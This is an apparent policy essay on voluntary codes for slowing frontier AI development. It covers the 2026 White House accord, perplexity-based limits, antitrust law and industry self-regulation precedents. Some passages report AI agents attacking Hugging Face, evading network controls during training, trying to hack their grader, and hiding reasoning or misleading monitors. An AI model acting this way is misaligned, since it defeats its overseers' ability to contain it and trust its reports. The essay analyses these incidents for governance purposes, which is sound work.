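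That is a good argument for acting at once, but a weaker one for relying on the accord alone, because an accord on internal controls doesn't stop governments from negotiating a treaty at the same time. An international agreement would mainly add some assurance about what Chinese developers are doing, which the accord doesn't provide.

Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to the whole approach. He told NPR that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. Some liability may come without a new statute. A legal group has brought a class action in California against OpenAI under a state computer fraud law over the Hugging Face attack. If it wins, developers would face a penalty for the kind of incident the accord is meant to prevent.

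### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

The 2023 White House commitments were broader than the 2026 accord and had more signatories, but they named nobody to check compliance. The accord makes a series of people responsible for asking about compliance. Its controls also apply during training, so they cover some of the months before release that most testing misses.

On the other hand, the companies that made the 2023 pledges promised to report publicly on their models, which allowed Wang and colleagues to score their disclosures and rivals to read them. The accord makes most of the checking private. It may well improve safety practice inside the six companies more than the earlier pledges did, but outsiders may find it harder to tell whether it has.

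### From safer development to slower development

Earlier in September, Amodei had proposed something more ambitious than the accord. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Under this "pacing," companies would continue development but take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

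His plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order. The first is to embed evaluators in every frontier developer. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek a similar arrangement with authoritarian ones, if compliance can be verified.

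Amodei also answered the common question of what anyone would do with the extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought there was little to study because models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any significant way. Today's models can, so researchers can learn from their failures. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

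OpenAI made its proposal in two parts. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way of measuring progress. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and want a company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

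Apart from the risks of accidents and misuse, they argued, humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, better alignment research doesn't remove the need for a limit.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if companies agree on a numerical limit and a demanding test for exceeding it. It is fair if each company can decide that its own safeguards are sufficient, since companies already do this under their safety frameworks.

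Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is the company's own account, and the pause followed an embarrassing incident rather than being required by a rule. Still, it counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop, even briefly.

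### Measuring a model by its perplexity

Pachocki proposed to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The more probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity.

Suppose a test text has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Because there are three tokens, the perplexity is the cube root of the reciprocal, 64, which is 4. The model did as well as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

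Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

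Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt a common limit on loss, such as 0.70. No company would train a model below that limit until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

The measure has an advantage over the computing thresholds in European and Californian law. A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same amount of computation, and perplexity would reflect that improvement, while a computing threshold would not detect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right but thinks it is much better than computing power alone.

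Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands, but he judged shared safety measures more urgent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, this kind of information can make a close race more dangerous.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

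His main objection is that loss describes a model only after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, and much of its skill at science and coding comes from there. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

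| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most capable of the four models by loss but ranks third on the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index, so a limit on loss would have applied equally to both.

Kaplan also warned that a company can shift its measured loss by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test. Companies normally want a low loss, but one close to a limit would want its loss to look higher than it was, and making a model look worse is usually easier than making it look better.

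A limit might also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat the system that scores it. OpenAI's agents, for example, had tried to hack their grader.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit could slow AI progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52 per cent (plausible range 35 to 75) of the speed of the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies. If it does, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the companies in the data had no limit to work around.

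Half the pace would still be far more than any code has achieved so far. Kaplan's criticisms are mostly reasons to add other measures. He proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains three similar public indicators, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power.

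Verification is at least as difficult as the choice of measure. Each company calculates its loss on its own private code, so 0.76 at OpenAI may be equivalent to a different figure at Anthropic, and neither company can recalculate the other's. Only the trends are comparable. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check the results, whereas Kaplan's post includes embedded evaluators. An evaluator with access to several companies could run one secret test on all their models and tell each company only whether the others were within the limit. Companies would then learn whether their rivals were complying without learning much about their capabilities, which is preferable according to the racing models.

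### When holding back together may be illegal

Amodei warned in his September essay that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement among developers to delay better products would, at least on its face, do that.

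| What rival developers might do | How US antitrust law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Legal, even if the others then do the same |
| They jointly ask Congress for a legal limit | Generally protected as political speech |
| They share news of security flaws or agree on how to run a safety test | Usually legal, if it doesn't unfairly exclude other companies |
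| They agree not to train or release models above a set level | Risky, because customers lose better products |
| They agree on prices or divide up customers | Illegal, whatever the reason |

An agreement between AI developers to hold back may break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. American engineers once had a professional rule against competitive bidding, which they defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that an industry can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could reply that their agreement concerned a particular danger and left them free to compete on everything else, but a court might not accept that argument.

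The White House's approval wouldn't necessarily protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by arguing that federal officials had known of it and gone along with it.

This legal risk can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, a developer gets 3 if both wait and 2.5 if it ships while its rival waits. If the risk of a lawsuit lowers a developer's payoff by 0.6 whenever it holds back under an agreement, waiting together is worth 2.4, and shipping gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. American plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so damages could be large for companies with tens of millions of customers.

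Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Companies can already share test methods and fix vulnerabilities, and OpenAI needed no permission for its September pause. Amodei's case for a waiver is stronger for a binding agreement on a maximum level of capability, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

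Chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit in that headline against the four companies on 18 September. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case was less than three months old in early December, and antitrust suits often take longer than that to reach a first ruling on whether they can proceed.

The subscribers have a difficult case. Courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives expressing similar opinions in public is weak evidence of one. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend and gives the plaintiffs a chance to search the companies' emails. All four defendants signed the White House accord 11 days later, promising to meet regularly about safety standards.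 Their lawyers will presumably want them to avoid discussing release dates at those meetings.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. That preference makes sense, because companies with an exemption could use safety talks to keep out smaller competitors or agree on when to launch products, and customers would have trouble proving it. A joint decision to delay a technology also isn't always in the public interest. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

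The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but this guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers. A US waiver also wouldn't apply in Europe, where the EU's founding treaties specifically mention agreements that limit technical development.

If a law set the limit, companies would not need to agree on one among themselves or trust each other to adopt it voluntarily. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act would in effect allow a regulator to ban fully automated AI research.

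## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

Before the White House accord, companies in other industries had also written their own safety rules after alarming incidents. American nuclear power companies did so in 1979, and chemical manufacturers followed ten years later. In 1974 biologists went further and paused some of their own experiments. All three groups had reason to fear that the public or the government would otherwise restrict them, but their rules had very different effects.

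### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. Polls suggested that only people living near a chemical plant distinguished one company from another. The industry's main US trade association therefore adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

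The programme listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

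King and Lenox used a government database of toxic emissions to compare members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards.

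The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Still, they found no sign that members improved faster. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could advertise real reductions that had little to do with the programme.

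Companies that choose to join a voluntary code may differ from those that don't, so the effect of membership is hard to isolate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, although nothing had changed there.

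Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable non-members. Plants were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of cuts. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, they found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some analyses. They did not find in either version that membership reduced pollution on average.

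### Why poor performers join

A voluntary programme suffers from adverse selection when it mostly attracts the companies that outsiders least want in it. If the public can't tell members apart, it will judge each one by the average. This helps dirty companies and hurts clean ones, so dirty companies have more reason to join. As they join, the average falls and the programme becomes less attractive to clean companies.

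Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes adverse selection, in which worse performers are more likely to join, from moral hazard, in which a company joins and then neglects the work because nobody checks. Adverse selection could explain why Responsible Care's members were dirtier at the start. Moral hazard is a better explanation for Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's result, because they tried to correct for who joined.

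However, Responsible Care didn't decline as the theory might suggest. King and Lenox found no surge of dirty companies joining the programme or clean ones leaving it after 1990. They also mention that members may have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

So far, several serious rivals have each stayed out of at least one AI code, which is a different problem from adverse selection. Adverse selection may become more of a problem if customers start to require membership, because developers with weak safeguards would then have a reason to join.

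### Fewer accidents, and what auditors added

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

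One likely reason for the contrast is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, a code works best when it helps companies do what is already in their interest. AI developers would then be more willing to share ways of preventing model theft than to delay a profitable release for the public's sake.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which seemed to answer the main criticism of the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants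 and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement.

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution, not whether it kept its pollution below a set limit. The White House accord has a similar weakness because each developer sets its own minimum standards.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. The 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked at the time and examined it as a possible model for the oil industry.

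INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, and the rest were peer reviewers on loan from the industry, who could not come from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks at the site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

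Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that one executive called the system "management by embarrassment".

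The utilities' jointly owned insurer could see INPO's grades and charged well-rated sites less for cover against plant damage, so poor grades also cost money. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO couldn't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner resisted. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, an industry panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO got its way, but it took more than three years and needed the regulator's help. The two bodies still work together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of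 America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

The utilities accepted this because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of one utility told his peers. Taylor and Wolak explain that a frightened public could demand the closure of every nuclear plant and still have electricity from other sources.

INPO also learned that circulating inspection reports widely can make them less frank. At first it sent each plant's report to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their language because chief executives were nervous about how others might use the reports. INPO then began sending each full report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's head said discussions became more candid. The public never sees the grades, but under a similar arrangement, AI developers' chief executives would at least learn how their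 rivals were doing.

Unplanned shutdowns at American nuclear plants became rarer after Three Mile Island, and the risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest. It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because every nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving none for comparison. The NRC also tightened its oversight, and better operators took over many plants. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution.

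The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) never asked its members to produce less. The average plant ran at under half its capacity in the early 1970s and at about 91 per cent in 2010. INPO is evidence that rivals can raise one another's safety standards, but we can learn little from it about whether they can agree to slow down.

### The pause in gene splicing

Biologists agreed to stop some of their research, at least briefly. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Berg postponed the experiment.

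In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to do the same. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they wanted to stop experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered gene cloning, so some of the field's leaders were asking for limits on their own research.

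The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and decided the research could resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the rules matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. Laboratories doing the riskiest work needed airlocks, and researchers had to shower before leaving. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

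Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine agrees. The moratorium was short and narrow, and a conference was due to review it. Scientists also preferred to write the rules before politicians did. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money, which gave the later guidelines some force. Researchers probably also worried that ignoring the moratorium would put their next grant at risk.

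Researchers also gave up little by pausing, because there were no products to sell yet. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Filing a patent didn't violate the pause, but the insulin case suggests that the rules were harder to keep once a valuable product was at stake.

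Experience later showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could amend its guidelines accordingly. Nobody knows whether the scientists would have kept waiting if the dangers had proved serious and the pause had lasted for years.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Andrew King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The three cases suggest that the number of members and how directly they compete also matter.

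| | Responsible Care | INPO | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities | Scientists worldwide |
| Shared threat | Public distrust and stricter laws | Closure of every plant | Laws restricting research |
| Checks | By members themselves, then by auditors | By INPO staff and peers | Mostly informal during the pause |
| Penalty in reserve | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Dearer insurance or closure by the regulator | Loss of research funding |
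| Competition | In many of the same markets | Little, at regulated prices | For discoveries, and later for products |

Frontier AI has few enough developers that its leaders could meet in one room to sign the White House accord. In a small group, one large member may benefit enough from a better industry reputation to justify paying for precautions that others neglect. King and Lenox give the chemical company DuPont as an example. But unlike INPO's members, AI developers do not all answer to one national regulator, since several important ones are in China.

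A shared reputation helps explain why an industry adopts a code. Nash, who studied American trade associations, found that they had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or considered unsafe. But a shared reputation isn't enough to make a code work, since the chemical companies had one too. The nuclear companies faced a much worse threat, because one accident could close all their plants.

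AI developers are only partly in that position. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face increased political pressure on the whole industry. But when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, competing models stayed on sale. Gas can replace nuclear power, but people who give up one AI model will often switch to another, so a developer might profit from a rival's accident. Taylor and Wolak make a related point about banks, which are so important to the economy that one bank's failure seldom threatens the industry's existence. Governments that consider AI essential to national power may protect developers in the same way.

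This could change after a serious accident. The oil spill commission noted that nuclear utilities were fragmented and largely kept to themselves before Three Mile Island.

Outside inspection would be harder to copy. Nuclear utilities lent one another inspectors, but OpenAI would probably not want Google's engineers to examine its unreleased models. The oil spill commission expected drilling companies to have similar worries about trade secrets and to fear antitrust claims. Government institutes and independent evaluators could inspect AI models instead, if they had enough staff. In 2010, INPO had a budget of $99 million, salaries that matched the industry's and about 400 employees, more than ten times as many as the EU's unit for evaluating AI models.

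An AI inspectorate would also need to be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that the standards had increasingly come to require only what almost every operator could already meet. The White House task force would risk similarly weak standards if it let AI developers set up their own standards organisation.

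Europe has a regulator to fall back on, the AI Office, but the United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. The export controls the US government used against Anthropic in June weren't based on any agreed safety standard. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations found serious problems at a plant, it told the NRC, whereas the accord's auditors will report to a committee of the developer's own board. None of the main AI codes links a developer's insurance to an inspection grade, although companies could arrange that without a new law.

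The largest difference is how the members compete. Nuclear utilities rarely sold to the same customers, and regulators usually limited what they could charge. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a more reckless neighbour, and one that took risks to keep running could gain little extra profit.

Taylor and Wolak warned that competitive electricity markets could weaken this protection. At a typical price of $55 per megawatt-hour and a running cost of $15, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above its running costs. When the price reaches $3,000, as it did in Texas in the summer of 2011, the reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, so its owner has a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown. AI developers face a similar temptation with every major release, and their customers can switch to a rival the same day.

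## The argument that voluntary instruments cannot restrain competition, premise by premise

AI developers whose customers can switch to a rival the same day have a strong reason not to wait. Many people conclude that principles, testing bodies and company codes can't hold them back. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers and states gain by moving first, and safeguards take time.
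2. They will give up that gain only if something makes holding back pay better than going ahead.
3. The present instruments don't make it pay.
4. So these instruments don't restrain the pace of development.

The argument doesn't assume that anyone is greedy, since a company that sincerely believes it is more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to stay ahead of them. Someone who accepts the argument can also agree that codes improve testing and security, but not that they slow developers down.

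Some defenders of this argument work for the developers. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". A GovAI review of Anthropic's new policy criticised the loss of the promise but accepted that the collective action problem is real. Karpf, a critic of the industry, shares the premise about incentives in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026): "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money".

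### Does moving first always pay?

Developers have sometimes held back a model, or stopped training one, when no agreement required it.

| What the developer held back | Its stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full GPT-2 model, February 2019 | People might use it to produce fake news and spam | Full release after nine months |
| Anthropic's first Claude, summer 2022 | A launch might set off a race | Release in March 2023, after ChatGPT |
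| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Its hacking skills | A version with more safeguards went on sale two months later |
| OpenAI's training of its newest models, September 2026 | An AI agent got around network restrictions | Training resumed after 11 days |

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 until OpenAI had launched ChatGPT that November. Google had kept a capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public since 2021, partly out of concern for its reputation, but released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Both companies held back until a rival released a chatbot, then soon released their own. The argument predicts this, but so does the assurance game, in which developers hold back only while their rivals do.

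Mythos Preview is the most disputed case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could on its own find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, to help them strengthen their defences. In a footnote, the company adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit the release.

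Marcus writes scornfully in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation leapt after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. According to Fortune (2026), the public release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Limited access can also protect a company's lead. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* explains that open models, mostly Chinese, soon copy the abilities of leading American models once those are on sale.

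There is also good evidence for caution. Stratechery sympathises with the cynics but considers the careful rollout justified, and Amazon researchers got past the public version's safeguards within days of its release. Anthropic may well have had both motives. The cynical explanation weakens the argument more, because if withholding a model can raise a company's value, moving first is not always an advantage.

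Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, but its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A company can delay a release without slowing its research, as long as its researchers can use the new model to build the next one.

The same caution applies to the models described in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told Mills that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. According to these sources, the models are hard to contain in tests, and some hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it.

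Keeping such a model off the market is cautious, but it also makes business sense, since a product that its maker can't control could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Both companies have used unreleased models for research, and one version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some insiders want to stop training new models, while others would reserve future ones for internal use, which would slow releases but not necessarily development.

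Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delay in training a recent model.

A pause in training is better evidence of restraint, because it can delay the next model as well as the current one. OpenAI paused training twice in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. In September, an agent in training used a gap in the network controls to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the training run involved, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, but ChatGPT's users noticed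 no change.

Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission.

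Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Rivals were unlikely to overtake it in 11 days. OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it appeared to, because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan so it could serve existing ones.

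At least one delay began with a government request rather than with the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

The gain from moving first is therefore small enough that developers sometimes wait. But none of the delays in 2026 seems to have put a developer behind its competitors, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if waiting meant falling behind.

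### Does restraint have to be made to pay?

In an assurance game, a developer will hold back without any penalty or reward if it has good evidence that its rivals are holding back too. Whether the argument works therefore depends on which game AI developers are playing.

| Observation | In a prisoner's dilemma | In an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A developer learns for certain that its rivals are waiting | It ships anyway | It waits |
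| Inspectors confirm that every developer is keeping its promises | Nobody slows down without a penalty | Developers slow down |
| Executives say they would slow down if everyone did | Likely | Likely |

Most of the available evidence is of the kind in the last row. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune reported that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had already signed the employees' statement in July. These people may be entirely sincere, but even in a prisoner's dilemma, every developer would rather they all wait than all ship, and can say so without giving anything up.

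Developers' behavior when a rival stops is better evidence. In June 2026, US government export controls kept Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI knew its main rival wasn't selling them, but kept preparing to launch GPT-5.6. This fits the prisoner's dilemma slightly better, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic hadn't chosen to stop, could return at any time and could still train new models. OpenAI therefore had no restraint to match.

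Anthropic's behaviour that year is just as hard to interpret. According to 北京商报, it paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. A company following OpenAI's example might have done the same, but Anthropic was responding to break-ins by its own models.

Companies' internal papers would be more informative, because they might record how much revenue a company expected to lose by delaying a launch, and whether it changed its decision when a rival's plans changed. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside every frontier developer could also test whether information alone is enough to make companies slow down. If the evaluators confirmed that every company was being careful and the companies kept racing anyway, they would need penalties to slow down.

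### Penalties that don't come from an agreement

Even if an agreement contains no penalty, customers, employees, insurers, investors and legislators can make haste expensive.

Anthropic's promise to pause is a useful test of whether concern for reputation can restrain a developer. GovAI's reviewers thought the promise had made it riskier for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, because that would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. When Anthropic withdrew the promise, some people lost trust in the company, but its business didn't obviously suffer. By September, as Karpf points out, Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI.

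Employees have more power, because companies can't easily replace them. Stratechery argues that OpenAI lost its lead partly because of internal conflict, which led many talented employees to leave, many of them for Anthropic. Altman's talk of a joint pause in September followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to Siddiqui. But researchers who leave a careless company for a more careful one still help their new employer compete.

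Employees do not always side with caution either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose duty was to the company's mission rather than its profits, dismissed Altman. The board's reasons are still disputed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within a week.

Insurers could charge careless developers more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with badly run plants. But in late 2025 several large American insurers instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company that uses AI without cover may choose its supplier more carefully, but an exclusion doesn't reward developers that have better safeguards.

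Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it would delay its next training run, which is some evidence that investors tolerate caution. That tolerance makes it easier for a developer to wait, but it doesn't penalize one that rushes. According to Karpf, Anthropic advertised a potential market of $30 trillion before it went public. Shareholders who invested for a share of that market may become less patient if a rival starts to take it.

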